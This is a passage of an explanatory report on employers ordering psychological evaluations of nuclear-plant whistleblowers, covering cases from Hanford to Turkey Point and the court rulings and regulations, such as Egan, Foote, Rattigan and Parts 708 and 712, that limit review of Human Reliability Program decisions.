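Bricker worked at Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant, which restarted in 1983 after several years out of use. According to The Seattle Times' *The Plot To Get Ed Bricker* (1990), he complained that uncertified operators worked in the control room and that people handled plutonium behind windows too etched and stained to see through. He and others also found that the plant's blueprints left out new pipes and valves, so a worker could misroute plutonium slurry and set off a nuclear chain reaction.

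Bricker moved to Hanford's waste tanks in 1984 but kept complaining. In March 1986 he secretly contacted a congressional investigator and left a phone message with a safety complaint for the Department of Energy's Hanford manager. The department was supposed to keep such complaints confidential, but the manager called Rockwell's president, so Rockwell knew about the complaint some seven months before it ordered Bricker to see the psychologist. Rockwell said it gave the order because he had walked out of a meeting, and it threatened to fire him if he refused.

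The psychologist, Ray Booth, told the New York Times reporter Matthew Wald, "Nothing derogatory came out of my evaluation of him." Wald (1989) reported in *4 Say Atom Industry Ordered Counseling And Harrassed Them* that over four and a half years Booth had seen about six Hanford workers after they complained about safety. Managers had referred some of them, while others came on their own because confronting their bosses was stressful. Booth thought the referral system was open to abuse but said he was unlikely to know if a manager was abusing it.

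Rockwell's campaign against Bricker became organized in January 1987, after he spoke to a reporter. Internal memos show that the general manager ordered an "action plan" for Bricker's "timely termination". Security staff called the operation "Special Item - Mole", visited his coworkers at home and asked for his medical records. Rockwell did not assign an official to look into the hazards he had reported until later, and that official concluded that the company had already resolved them.

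John Spear, the Labor Department investigator, concluded in 1990 that Rockwell had violated Bricker's rights in retaliation for his complaints. He found that Westinghouse, which took over Hanford in mid-1987, and the Department of Energy had done the same to a lesser degree. Spear cited the psychologist's visit as a sign that the Mole operation had turned managers and employees against Bricker. The operation cannot explain the October order, which came three months before it began. Spear separately found that the order was wholly unjustified, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what Rockwell did afterwards.

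Bricker also said that Westinghouse sent him for a psychological evaluation. Westinghouse told Wald that it had asked only for a "comprehensive medical evaluation", because Bricker had written that work was causing him stress, and that any psychological examination was the clinic's decision. Bricker replied that the clinic psychologist's notes recorded a request from Westinghouse. His lawyer, Thomas Carpenter of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, said the notice came five hours after Bricker filed a safety complaint with the department. The timing is suspicious, but a written report of stress is also an ordinary reason to send someone to a clinic.

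Bricker sued both contractors, alleging among other things that they had forced him to see psychologists to discredit and humiliate him. Alan McDonald, the federal judge, never ruled on whether this was true. McDonald (1991) explained in *Bricker v. Rockwell Hanford Operations, Div. of Rockwell Int'l Corp* that no statute then protected workers at contractor-run weapons plants from reprisal for reporting hazards. Bricker therefore relied on the Constitution, which courts sometimes let people enforce against federal officials even where Congress has provided no right to sue. McDonald refused to extend that remedy to him. Congress had considered several bills to protect these workers and passed none, which McDonald called "deliberate inaction".

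Bricker's success at the Labor Department also weakened his case. He had complained under a Department of Energy order that gave employees 30 days to report discrimination, and the investigation had ended with recommendations for back pay, expenses and the removal of negative references from his files. McDonald took this as evidence that the existing remedies could work and dismissed the constitutional claims, leaving Bricker free to bring his state-law claims elsewhere. Part 708 took effect in April 1992, about seven months after the dismissal.

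### Inez Austin and the company psychiatrist

Inez Austin, a senior engineer at Hanford, sat on a panel that had to approve major work on the site's radioactive waste tanks. In June 1990 she refused to sign a safety report that would have let Westinghouse pump liquid out of two tanks containing ferrocyanide, a chemical that can heat up and explode if it dries out. Westinghouse argued that the sludge would stay moist and that earlier pumping of 15 such tanks had caused no explosions. In August a draft GAO report concluded that nobody knew enough about the waste to rule out an explosion, and Westinghouse halted the pumping.

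Austin resigned from the panel in July. She said that managers then docked her pay, put a critical letter in her file and left her without work for two weeks. According to The Seattle Times' *Hanford Whistle-Blower* (1990), a personnel officer told her to see the company psychiatrist out of concern for her mental health, and someone repeated the suggestion months later. Westinghouse moved her into a trailer near the psychiatrist's office, and she was told the location would be convenient. A company spokesman said he knew of no such advice and that Westinghouse had reprimanded her for missing work and a panel meeting.

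It is unclear how much pressure the company put on Austin. The Seattle Times described the later approach as a suggestion, but *Hanford whistleblower settles* (Sivula, 1990) reported her saying that managers had ordered her to undergo an evaluation. Neither account describes her undergoing one. A personnel officer may have been sincerely worried about an engineer in distress, and Austin cried while describing her treatment to a reporter. But her distress followed months of conflict over a safety judgment that GAO's draft largely supported, so it is poor evidence that her judgment was unsound in June.

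The Labor Department was investigating Austin's complaint when she settled that December. Westinghouse agreed to withdraw the reprimand, let her remove derogatory material about the tank dispute from her files, improve her performance rating and give her a month's paid leave. In return, she dropped the complaint and agreed not to take part in legal action against the company. Westinghouse admitted no wrongdoing, and its president, Roger Nichols, said the agreement was not a judgment on the merits. He conceded that the company's system for handling employee concerns "didn't work in this case", according to the Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Controversy is settled at Hanford* (1990). The settlement gave Austin much of what she could have won, but it ended the investigation most likely to establish who had told her to see a psychiatrist, and why.

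Austin had also told reporters, the day before the settlement, that someone had tried to take away her Q clearance. Company officials told Sivula that her manager and many others had only received a call reminding them about a routine yearly check on which employees still needed clearances. Austin called it a "bizarre coincidence" but gave the officials the benefit of the doubt. If the company's account is right, she had mistaken a routine check for reprisal. Someone who has already been punished may well fear even a routine review.

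By April 1996, Austin and two other whistleblowers had lost their jobs at Hanford. The Spokesman-Review's *O'Leary Questions 3 Layoffs* reported that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary wanted mediators to look into why. The article does not link Austin's departure to a psychological evaluation.

### Three accounts from other sites

Wald also interviewed three workers from other sites. Two of them spoke on condition that he not name them.

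| Worker | Concern | Referral, by the worker's account | Employer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Branham, equipment operator and union officer, Fernald, Ohio | Safety grievances, and poor emergency preparations after a uranium release in 1983 | Ordered to see a psychiatrist in 1985, during contract negotiations, and went | The former operator had no record of asking him to go |
| Tool and die maker, Rocky Flats, Colorado | Fraud in a plant workshop, and later lapses in procedure | Ordered to see a psychiatrist after each round of complaints | Rockwell officials said before the later referral that he was under emotional strain; a spokesman called talk of harassment "ludicrous" |
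| Engineer, Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, New York | Asbestos contamination and weak fire protection | Told to see a named psychologist after a demotion, and refused | General Electric denied ordering it and said he had performed poorly |

The Rocky Flats worker was right about the fraud. Employees had been using government materials to build grandfather clocks and hardwood staircases, and Rockwell gave up $150,000 of its management fee to make up for it. But this does not show that his report caused the referrals. Branham's case is harder to interpret because he was bargaining for the union at the time, and a company might want to unsettle a negotiator whether or not he had complained about safety. Branham agreed to go because he feared for his job, and later wondered whether speaking up had been worth it.

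Carpenter represented Austin and all four of the workers in Wald's article. That is no reason to disbelieve them, but all five accounts come from clients of one lawyer at a group that specialized in such complaints, so they are not independent samples of life at the weapons plants. Nobody published a count of how many workers the contractors sent for evaluation without any safety dispute, which is needed to tell whether they singled out critics.

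### Complaints that never reached a ruling

Complaints about vetting tend to drop out of OHA whistleblower cases before the judge rules on them. The hearing in Leslie Smith's case, for example, dealt only with her firing. This limits the use of OHA's decisions, which should otherwise be the best source on later cases because they come with sworn testimony.

Barbara Nabb, a machinist at Rocky Flats, refused to label drums of hazardous waste as dry because she believed they contained liquid. In the Department of Energy's *Initial Agency Decision* (1999), OHA's hearing officer found that two successive contractors had taken reprisals against her. She had also alleged that one of them, Kaiser-Hill, took steps in 1995 to get her clearance revoked. The hearing officer dismissed that claim before the hearing because Part 708 did not authorize the relief she wanted, so she got no ruling on her clearance.

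Micheal Ramirez, a radiation control technician at Los Alamos, told his employer's concerns office in September 2024 that managers had retaliated against him, citing a "suspicious" drug test as one example. He said he had criticized his supervisors' response to two contamination incidents that January. The contractor fired him in February 2025 for spreading sexual remarks about a coworker, which he denied making. His Part 708 complaint covered only his leave and dismissal, not the drug test, and the judge denied it in the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026). The judge believed a colleague and the contaminated worker over Ramirez about what happened during the first incident, so the drug test may have had an innocent explanation too, but the decision does not settle whether it did.

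The hearing rule for HRP revocations, which FindLaw reproduces, does not require the employee to show an official's motive, although these hearings would seem a more natural place for such disputes. Without a published ruling, it is unclear whether a judge would treat a supervisor's malice as an extraordinary circumstance or as a reason to doubt the supervisor's account.

The shortage may exist partly because doubts about HRP participants can end up in clearance hearings. In a 2026 case, a Department of Energy judge declined to restore the clearance of an employee who had been in the program. Every participant needs a Q clearance, so that decision is enough to keep someone out of HRP without a hearing on the certification itself.

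The small number of decisions is therefore weak evidence that reprisal is rare. An employee who obeys an order to see a psychologist and then stops complaining leaves no public record, and a settlement like Austin's produces no finding on whether reprisal occurred. An employer falsely accused of reprisal may also settle to end the publicity, so unresolved cases cannot be assumed to involve reprisal.

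### Outside the Human Reliability Program

The closest parallel to an HRP removal is an Army case. Donald Van Winkle, who worked at the Blue Grass chemical weapons depot in Kentucky, alleged that officials disqualified him from the Chemical Personnel Reliability Program in retaliation for activity protected by two environmental laws. A Labor Department judge held that the department could not review the disqualification. The department's review board disagreed and sent the case back, which allowed him to argue about motive, according to PEER's *Complainant's Opening Brief on Remand* (2011). PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, argues Van Winkle's side in the brief, so it is better evidence of the board's ruling than of the Army's motive.

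Roman Gonzales, a security police officer, had more success against Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory. A jury found that the company had retaliated against him in violation of disability law and discriminated against him because it regarded him as disabled. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that courts may review some fitness-for-duty decisions even in security-sensitive jobs. However, Gonzales had not reported a safety hazard.

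### When the signs of illness are specific

Employers sometimes have strong grounds for a referral. The Department of Energy (2026) describes a clearance case in which an employee told her site's occupational medicine office that a "black ops" group had stolen and infiltrated her devices. Staff had already noticed her heightened anxiety and some unusual thoughts. Her employer scanned her work devices and found them clean. The medical office sent her to an emergency room and declared her unfit for duty until the results came back. She returned to work in February 2025 with some restrictions.

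Her claim was, on its face, a report of a security breach. If she had later alleged reprisal, the scan would have mattered as much as the medical opinion, because it shows that somebody checked whether her claim was true. In another recent case, the local security office received a report in July 2025 of "bizarre" behavior by an employee, who saw a Department of Energy psychologist that September. The judge declined to restore her clearance.

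Neither case involved a claim of reprisal, and no published whistleblower decision appears to involve weighing a protected disclosure against clinical evidence this specific. Rockwell said it sent Bricker to Booth because Bricker had left a meeting.

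## Foote v. Moniz and the limits of outside review

Federal courts will usually refuse to hear from an employee who suspects a corrupt motive for losing HRP certification. The leading decision is *Foote v. Moniz* (2014), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to hear a claim that an HRP psychologist had recommended against an applicant because of his race.

Ronnie Foote wanted a Department of Energy job that required certification. Daniel Seagrave, a psychologist at the National Nuclear Security Administration, evaluated him, and the department refused to certify him. Foote sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, and argued the appeal himself.

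Foote was an applicant who alleged discrimination, but the ruling matters to whistleblowers because its reasoning would apply equally to an employee who alleged reprisal. The case is not evidence that officials use HRP against whistleblowers, since Foote's suit did not involve a report of a hazard. The court also did not decide whether Seagrave was biased.

### From Egan to Foote

The Egan rule comes from a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him a security clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

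The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and the Court took that to include control over who sees military secrets. A clearance decision is also a prediction about what someone might do later, perhaps under pressure. The Court called this "an inexact science at best" and did not think an outside body could determine how much risk was acceptable. The board would also have applied a different standard of proof. Officials may grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, but the board would have asked which side's case was more likely true, so it could have restored a clearance to someone about whom officials still had real doubts.

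The Court left one way out, which is that Congress can authorize review if it does so specifically.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote the opinion in *Foote* and divided the case into two questions. The first was whether HRP certification is the kind of judgment that *Egan* protects. He concluded that it is, because HRP rests partly on the same executive order as the clearance at issue in *Egan*, every participant needs a Q clearance, and certifying officials try to predict behavior. The court had already extended *Egan* beyond clearance decisions in the strict sense by applying it to a decision not to post a Foreign Service officer overseas.

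Kavanaugh then asked whether Seagrave was among the officials trained and authorized to make that judgment. Part 712 sets education and experience requirements for Designated Psychologists, and the department had assigned Seagrave to do these evaluations. Those facts were enough to protect his recommendation from review, even though Foote's entire complaint was that the recommendation was corrupt.

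### Prediction and motive

The argument for leaving predictions about a worker's reliability to the executive is strong, because a judge who ordered the department to return someone to work with nuclear weapons would be accepting a risk on the public's behalf without the training to estimate it.

The same argument applies less obviously to motive, because whether a psychologist held someone's race against him is a question about the past, and juries answer such questions in ordinary discrimination cases. The D.C. Circuit's *Rattigan v. Holder* (2011) explains why this is difficult in security cases. Typically, the employer offers a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee tries to show that the reason is a pretext. Jurors judge this partly by how good the reason is, since a weak one looks like an excuse. When the reason is a security concern, they therefore end up judging how serious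 that concern was.

That explanation is most convincing when the evidence of bias is circumstantial. If a psychologist had written in an email that he would fail every Black applicant, a jury could find bias without judging anyone's reliability. The 2011 opinion quotes an earlier ruling that courts must weigh the official reason even when there is independent evidence of motive, presumably because the official might have reached the same result anyway. But a court could address that possibility by ordering a new evaluation by a different psychologist, which would leave the prediction to the department.

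The D.C. Circuit has since moved further from that kind of compromise. Jason Lee, an FBI employee of Chinese ancestry, failed two polygraph tests and lost his clearance. Before a third test in 2018, he admitted he had been a source for articles critical of the FBI's polygraph practices. The test ended when he refused to answer more questions about what he had told the media, and the FBI later fired him. Lee alleged discrimination and said the examiner had failed him in retaliation for speaking to the press. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that *Egan* barred both his constitutional and Title VII claims.

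Singh's *National Security or Nothing to See?* describes Lee's argument as a claim of retaliation for whistleblowing. That argument is closer to the HRP problem than Foote's, but Lee went to the media. A court could in theory treat a report to an inspector general differently, though nothing in the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that it would. The court did preserve an older ruling that lets employees challenge the methods officials use to gather information, such as questions about mental health, provided they do not contest an individual decision. An HRP participant might therefore be able to challenge a type of question that psychologists ask everyone, but not the conclusion a psychologist drew about her.

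### When the problem is safety

*Egan* concerned access to classified information, but HRP officials can also remove someone over a safety problem unrelated to disloyalty. In *Sanchez v. United States Department of Energy* (2017), the Tenth Circuit considered whether *Egan*'s rule still applies in such cases.

Sigiefredo Sanchez relayed directions to convoys carrying nuclear weapons and materials. Five months after he was certified, he mixed up words and numbers while reading a report aloud, giving trip "Q12-345" as "345-Q12". Psychologists found a language disorder he had not known about, and the department revoked his certification. The department's lead psychologist agreed in testimony that the reason was safety rather than security. The Tenth Circuit followed *Foote* anyway, because a dispatcher who misreads a location can put the country at risk.

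Sanchez nevertheless won part of his appeal. He had accepted that he could not do HRP work, and his own psychologist agreed. He objected to being fired two years before he could retire, when the department had 29 vacancies that did not require certification. The court let that disability claim proceed because he was not challenging the revocation itself. It dismissed his claim that the supervisor who decided his case was biased, because that claim challenged the motive for the revocation.

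A whistleblower could try to make the same distinction by suing over a refusal to move her to other work, without contesting the loss of certification. She would have to give up the argument she probably cares about most, and she would still need a law that let her sue.

### Rattigan and the knowing lie

Wilfred Rattigan's case created a narrow exception to *Egan*. Rattigan, a Black man of Jamaican descent who had converted to Islam, headed the FBI's office in Saudi Arabia. In 2001 he accused three supervisors in Washington of discrimination. One of them sent agent Donovan Leighton to work in the office for three weeks. Leighton later wrote a memo reporting that Rattigan sometimes wore Saudi clothes at the embassy, that Saudi officials were trying to find him a wife, and that he gave wild parties attended by "nurses", which Leighton suspected meant prostitutes.

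A supervisor whom Rattigan had accused forwarded the memo to the FBI's Security Division. An investigator interviewed sixteen employees and concluded that the women were in fact nurses. Rattigan kept his clearance and sued for retaliation, and a jury awarded him $300,000.

The D.C. Circuit threw out the verdict in 2011 because the trial judge had let jurors assess the Security Division's decision to investigate, but it allowed Rattigan to try again against the supervisors. It reasoned that *Egan* protects the judgments of trained security staff, while colleagues who only refer concerns to them have no authority to decide anything. It also held that a referral can count as retaliation even when the employee keeps the clearance, if the prospect of one might deter a reasonable worker from complaining. That holding would help someone in Leslie Smith's position at Y-12, whose psychologist recommended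 recertifying her after a harsh checklist.

The government asked the court to reconsider. A presidential order expects clearance holders to report any information, including rumors, that raises doubts about a colleague, and the government argued that fear of lawsuits would discourage them. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit majority found this argument "quite powerful" and narrowed its ruling. An employee can now succeed only by showing that someone with a retaliatory or discriminatory motive knowingly passed on false information. Kavanaugh dissented from both opinions. He thought *Egan* covered reports as much as final decisions, and that agencies could discipline people who lied.

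The judges were trying to prevent a chilling effect on reports about colleagues, but their solution puts people who report hazards at risk. A resentful supervisor can pass on a rumor he thinks is probably untrue, and the target cannot use *Rattigan* against him unless he knows it is false.

Rattigan eventually lost. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the appeals court ruled in 2015 that a retaliatory motive and knowledge that the claims were false "must unite in the same person". It found no evidence that Leighton had a reason to retaliate, since Rattigan had not accused him of anything. The supervisors may have had a reason, but Rattigan could not show that they knew whether Leighton's claims were true.

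### Could Rattigan reach an HRP checklist?

A supervisor who fills in an HRP checklist resembles the supervisors in *Rattigan* more than the psychologist in *Foote*, because he reports someone's behavior and other people decide what it means. But Part 712 makes his review a formal part of certification, and the Tenth Circuit listed "specially trained managers" among the officials who oversee the process. A court could therefore treat him as one of the protected decision makers.

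If a court did apply *Rattigan*, a claim based on the checklist would have one advantage over a claim based on Leighton's memo, because the same person often has both the grudge and firsthand knowledge of the facts. A supervisor who invented an outburst to punish an employee for a safety report might fit the test well, but one who repeated a coworker's invention without knowing it was false probably would not.

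Most checklist entries are also matters of degree. Smith would have had to show that her manager knew his remarks about her temper were false, but even the psychologist who defended her found them factual. The kind of lie the D.C. Circuit described does not include an exaggeration or a true report of behavior that the manager would have overlooked in anyone else.

*Rattigan* also does not create a right to sue. Title VII protects people who complain of discrimination, so a technician who reports a faulty alarm would need a different statute that covered her disclosure and allowed a lawsuit, and a court willing to extend *Rattigan* to that statute.

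The most recent appeals ruling on the exception makes that less likely. In *Shiba v. Mullin*, published by FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit considered the case of Dored Shiba, who lost a job offer in 2020 after his background check stalled. Shiba said the Department of Homeland Security was punishing him for earlier complaints of disability discrimination, and that an official had made a knowingly false referral about him in 2011. In April 2026 the judges wrote that it was "not clear" that *Rattigan* was compatible with *Egan*. They did not have to decide, because Shiba was suing over the job offer and not the referral. They also held that a long delay deserves the same protection as a refusal, so an agency that never finishes a clearance review may be as safe from suit as one that denies clearance.

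### A contractor's decision and the department's

The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026), decided a week before *Shiba*, gives many HRP employees a better argument. The argument depends on the division of powers in Part 712, which lets a contractor remove someone temporarily but leaves revocation to the department.

Roman Gonzales, the Idaho security officer whose disability verdict the court upheld, had taken prescribed opiates for a back injury for years with Battelle's knowledge. After a new doctor objected in 2018, a social worker who interviewed Gonzales for HRP called him unreliable. Battelle suspended his certification and moved him to the badging office at lower pay. It told the department he would have a substance abuse evaluation, but never arranged one or sent the case to the department for a final decision. Instead it withdrew his fitness-for-duty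 certificate under a separate rule, Part 1046, and fired him on that basis.

The Ninth Circuit held that *Egan* did not protect the fitness decision from review. Part 1046 sets medical and physical standards, such as a half-mile run in 4 minutes 40 seconds, and requires employers to comply with disability law. The judges thought the fitness decision was about whether a guard could do the job, while *Egan* was about whether someone might give away secrets. That distinction is hard to reconcile with *Sanchez*, where the problem was also an inability to do the job, but the judges said they agreed with *Foote*'s reasoning for decisions the department itself makes under HRP.

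The court also rejected Battelle's claim that *Egan* protected its temporary suspension of Gonzales's HRP certification, because the department had kept the power to revoke for itself. This may be the most useful statement in these rulings for an employee whose supervisor has used HRP against her, since it suggests that a court could examine a contractor's motive for a temporary removal without requiring proof of a knowing lie. Its weight is uncertain because Battelle had fired Gonzales over the other certificate, and the court could have upheld the verdict without that statement.

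The distinction could also give contractors a reason to press a weak case. Battelle was exposed to a legal claim partly because it never asked the department to decide. A contractor that forwards its concerns to the department and obtains a revocation can argue that the injury comes from a federal decision that no court may review.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in Idaho, Washington and California, where the Idaho laboratory, Hanford and Livermore are located, but not courts in New Mexico, home of Los Alamos, or Tennessee, home of Y-12.

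### Routes outside the courts

*Egan* limits review by outsiders, but the Office of Hearings and Appeals is part of the Department of Energy, so its judges can examine a revocation that a federal court would refuse to review. Other procedures are also available, though each has a gap.

| Route | Who decides | Main gap for an HRP employee |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing on a revocation | OHA | It does not cover a temporary removal, and the employee must show clear error or extraordinary circumstances |
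| Part 708 complaint | OHA | It covers reprisal by a contractor, not a revocation by the department, and the deadline is 90 days |
| Contractor whistleblower complaint under 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | The inspector general investigates and the agency head decides; the employee may then sue the contractor | The contractor may argue that *Egan* protects any step the department took |
| Clearance reprisal complaint under 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j) | The agency, with a further appeal inside the executive branch | It may not cover HRP certification |

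The inspector general's route deserves more attention than it usually gets. A contractor employee has three years to complain under § 4712, so she would still be in time if she realized that a bad checklist mattered only when she lost her job a few months later. An inspector general can also investigate the hazard she reported, which an HRP judge has no duty to do. But inspectors general cannot restore a certification themselves.

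Congress passed § 3341(j) in July 2014, two months after *Foote*. It forbids agency officials with authority over clearances from using that authority to punish someone for a lawful disclosure, such as one to a supervisor or an inspector general. The employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the agency's action. The agency can then prevail by showing that it would probably have done the same without the disclosure, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence contractors must meet under Part 708. Reviewers must also give the agency's view of the security threat "utmost deference".

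Section 3341(j) has protected contractor staff since 2018, but it is much less clear whether it covers HRP certification. The ban applies to security clearances and "access determinations", which the statute defines in terms of eligibility for classified information. HRP certification is separate from a clearance and mainly controls access to weapons and material. An employee could answer that two appeals courts have treated the two as equivalent under *Egan*, and that it would be unfair to treat certification as a clearance to block her lawsuit but not when she seeks the statute's protection. That argument is sensible, but to accept it a reviewer would have to stretch the statutory definition. No published ruling appears to settle the point.

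The protection is stronger if a department official suspends the employee's Q clearance, since that is plainly a clearance decision. It is weakest against a contractor's supervisor, who is not an agency official and usually has no authority over clearances. An employee with a complaint about a supervisor's checklist would do better to start with Part 708 or § 4712.

The statute expressly rules out judicial review, so it does not provide the specific permission that *Egan* requires. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 2024 that Congress had tried "neither to restrict, nor to make judicially reviewable" the executive's clearance decisions. Congress did not make those decisions reviewable, but the claim that it did not try to restrict them is hard to reconcile with a law that forbids officials to make them in retaliation.

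### The 2026 sunset proposal

HRP employees depend heavily on Part 708 because they have so little recourse in court, and in 2026 the Department of Energy came close to giving it an expiry date. On May 29 the department issued a rule to carry out a presidential order on energy regulation. Under the rule, Part 708 would have expired one year after the July 13 effective date unless officials extended it, and Part 712 would have had five years.

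The department said it gave Part 712 and six other sets of rules the longer period because they help it protect personnel, facilities, materials and information. It gave no separate reason for leaving Part 708 at one year, the default under the presidential order. It exempted several nuclear safety rules altogether, partly because the chance that they would expire might have a "chilling effect on the market" for contractors. It did not discuss whether workers would be less willing to report hazards if the rule protecting them might soon lapse.

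The department could have extended each rule repeatedly, by up to five years at a time, and it promised to ask for public comment before letting any rule lapse. But a rule would expire unless an official acted to extend it. According to Foley & Lardner, one commenter objected that this could happen even if the department never held the promised consultation. If nobody had extended Part 708, the HRP evaluations could have continued for four years after the department's main protection against reprisal by contractors expired. Section 4712 would have remained in force because it is a statute.

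The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving adverse comments. The withdrawal did not affect an identical proposal, published the same day as the rule, which kept the one-year and five-year periods (Department of Energy, 2026). That proposal was still pending in July, and the department had announced no date for a final decision. Parts 708 and 712 both remained in force without an expiry date.

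## Legal limits on psychiatric examinations as reprisal

Under Part 712, managers can refer an HRP participant for a psychological evaluation at any time, and no clause forbids using the referral as punishment. Congress and federal agencies have limited psychiatric examinations, or punished their misuse, in the civil service, the armed forces and commercial nuclear power. But most of those protections apply only when a manager singles someone out, and HRP examines every participant every year.

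### Federal employees and forced retirement

In the 1970s a federal manager could order an employee to take a fitness-for-duty examination, and the agency could retire anyone the examiner found mentally ill. Refusing could lead to dismissal, as in *Shao v. United States*, where an agency dismissed a man in March 1974 because he had not reported for a psychiatric examination. GAO's *Extent of Use and Application of Fitness-for-Duty Examinations by Federal Agencies* (1977) covered 2,518 cases since July 1973 in which agencies had asked employees to take fitness examinations, including referrals made for good reasons.

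Donald Soeken, a social worker at a Public Health Service clinic in Washington, carried out some of the psychiatric examinations. He concluded that most of the people he saw were not ill but had clashed with a boss, and that most were whistleblowers, according to Turner (2021), in *Donald Ray Soeken*. This was his impression rather than a count, and he later worked as an expert witness for whistleblowers. He also looked into the case of a secretary at the Department of Transportation who had reported padded overtime. She was diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia and left with a disability pension of $300 a month. Soeken reviewed her personnel files and decided that she had no mental disorder, though files are a weak basis for ruling one out.

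Soeken testified in February 1978 at hearings led by Gladys Spellman, a Maryland congresswoman who had received complaints from federal workers. That year, her House subcommittee reported that managers were using the examinations in personality conflicts and for retaliation (McPhie, 2014, *Whistleblowers must watch for retaliatory fitness-for-duty exams*). The Office of Personnel Management, which writes personnel rules for the civil service, responded with new limits in Part 339 of its regulations, which took effect in February 1984. It told agencies that they could no longer require an examination in most of the situations where they had used the old process.

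Under Part 339, an agency can order a medical examination mainly when the job has medical or physical standards or belongs to a medical evaluation program. Otherwise, it can offer an examination, which the employee can decline. For a psychiatric examination, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires either that a general medical examination has found no physical explanation for behavior that may affect safe and efficient work, or that the job's own standards specifically call for a psychiatric one.

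An employee can win under these limits without proving a bad motive. In *John Doe v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2012), an administrative officer had told her agency's deputy inspector general that someone kept breaking into her home, and had accused her managers of listening to her conversations. A manager ordered an examination, the agency's psychologist diagnosed a psychotic delusional disorder, and the agency put her on enforced leave. Her own doctor wrote that she was no danger to anyone and could return to work. The Merit Systems Protection Board reversed the leave because her job had no medical standards and the agency had no authority to order the examination, but it upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claims.

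In 1994, Congress barred officials from ordering psychiatric tests or examinations in reprisal for a disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* now lists "a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination" among the personnel actions it covers. Because the decision itself counts, an employee can complain before anyone examines her. The 1994 law also lets her show that the decision was linked to her disclosure with evidence that the official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

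Representative Frank McCloskey, who managed the bill in the House, named arbitrary psychiatric examinations and arbitrary suspensions of security clearances as abuses he wanted to stop. The bill gave only the examinations their own clause. A statement printed with the debate in the House of Representatives' *Reauthorizing the Office of Special Counsel* (1994) treated clearances as an example of the catch-all category "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". Because the Egan rule requires Congress to be specific, an employee has a stronger claim over a psychiatric order than over a lost clearance.

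Among federal employees who said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal for whistleblowing, the share who said it took the form of a fitness examination rose from 1.6 percent in 1992 to 6.1 percent in 2010. McPhie, a former chairman of the board then in private practice, called this a small but growing problem. The figures reflect what employees believed about their managers' motives, and more of them may have recognized an examination as possible reprisal once the law named it. Still, the increase suggests that the 1984 and 1994 reforms did not end the practice.

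The grounds for an examination have also widened. The wording Turner quoted in 2021 covers behavior that may affect "the vulnerability of business operations and information systems to potential threats". The 2010 version did not mention information systems. A manager might apply the new wording to someone about to leak secrets, but also to someone gathering documents for an inspector general.

### Service members and the cost of formality

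Commanders in the armed forces allegedly retaliated against people who complained by sending them for psychiatric evaluation or having them admitted to a psychiatric ward. Congress responded with section 546 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1993, passed in October 1992. The Defense Department implemented it through Directive 6490.1.

Except in an emergency, a commander had to consult a mental health professional before having a subordinate evaluated. The commander then had to give the service member written notice at least two business days before the appointment. The notice described the behavior behind the referral and explained how to reach a lawyer or an inspector general. Nobody could order an evaluation in reprisal for a lawful disclosure to Congress or an inspector general.

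In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, Congress repealed section 546 and replaced it with a looser provision, 10 U.S.C. § 1090a. After a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, untreated mental illness had become a greater concern than misused referrals, and a soldier who received a formal notice with a lawyer's telephone number could easily conclude that he was in trouble. The new law required the department to reduce the stigma of mental health care and promote its use on the same footing as other medical care. In its 2013 instruction, the department dropped the two-day written notice. A commander now tells the service member when and where to go, and says that there is no stigma in going.

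Congress kept the ban on retaliatory referrals, and service members may still contact a lawyer, an inspector general or a member of Congress about one. But they no longer have the commander's written reasons from before the referral, which were useful evidence because they made it harder for the commander to produce better reasons later. The argument that the old rules discouraged care is more persuasive for people who are struggling but not in crisis than for those in immediate danger, because the old rules had an exception for emergencies. People not in crisis are also a much larger group, and a commander might have left them alone to avoid the paperwork.

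### Diaz-Robainas and the threat to call the *Miami Herald*

Regino Diaz-Robainas was an engineer at Florida Power & Light (FP&L), which ran the Turkey Point nuclear plant. In 1990 and early 1991 he disagreed with his supervisor, Bob Wade, about several safety projects. He wanted to replace transmitters meant to detect a loss of pressure in an accident, because the manufacturer thought they might malfunction. Wade wanted to look at alternatives, including doing nothing. FP&L eventually replaced the transmitters.

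In February 1991 Wade rated Diaz-Robainas below average and wrote that Diaz-Robainas would not consider other people's opinions, particularly those of his supervisors. According to the Department of Labor's *Regino R. Diaz-Robainas v. Florida Power & Light Company* (1996), Diaz-Robainas then complained to John Hosmer, the director of nuclear engineering, that the rating was retribution for his stance on safety. He got a new supervisor, Basil Pagnozzi, and another poor rating. In May he took his concerns to the company's internal safety office.

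Early that July the president of FP&L's nuclear division asked his managers whether any employees in performance counseling might attract bad press or the attention of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. Hosmer named Diaz-Robainas and mentioned that he was under stress. The president suggested considering whether Diaz-Robainas was fit for duty. Hosmer read the regulations and spoke to another manager but did nothing more until July 26. That day Pagnozzi told him that Diaz-Robainas was threatening to go to the *Miami Herald* unless his lawyer could attend his next performance review, and Hosmer decided "on the spot" to question Diaz-Robainas's fitness.

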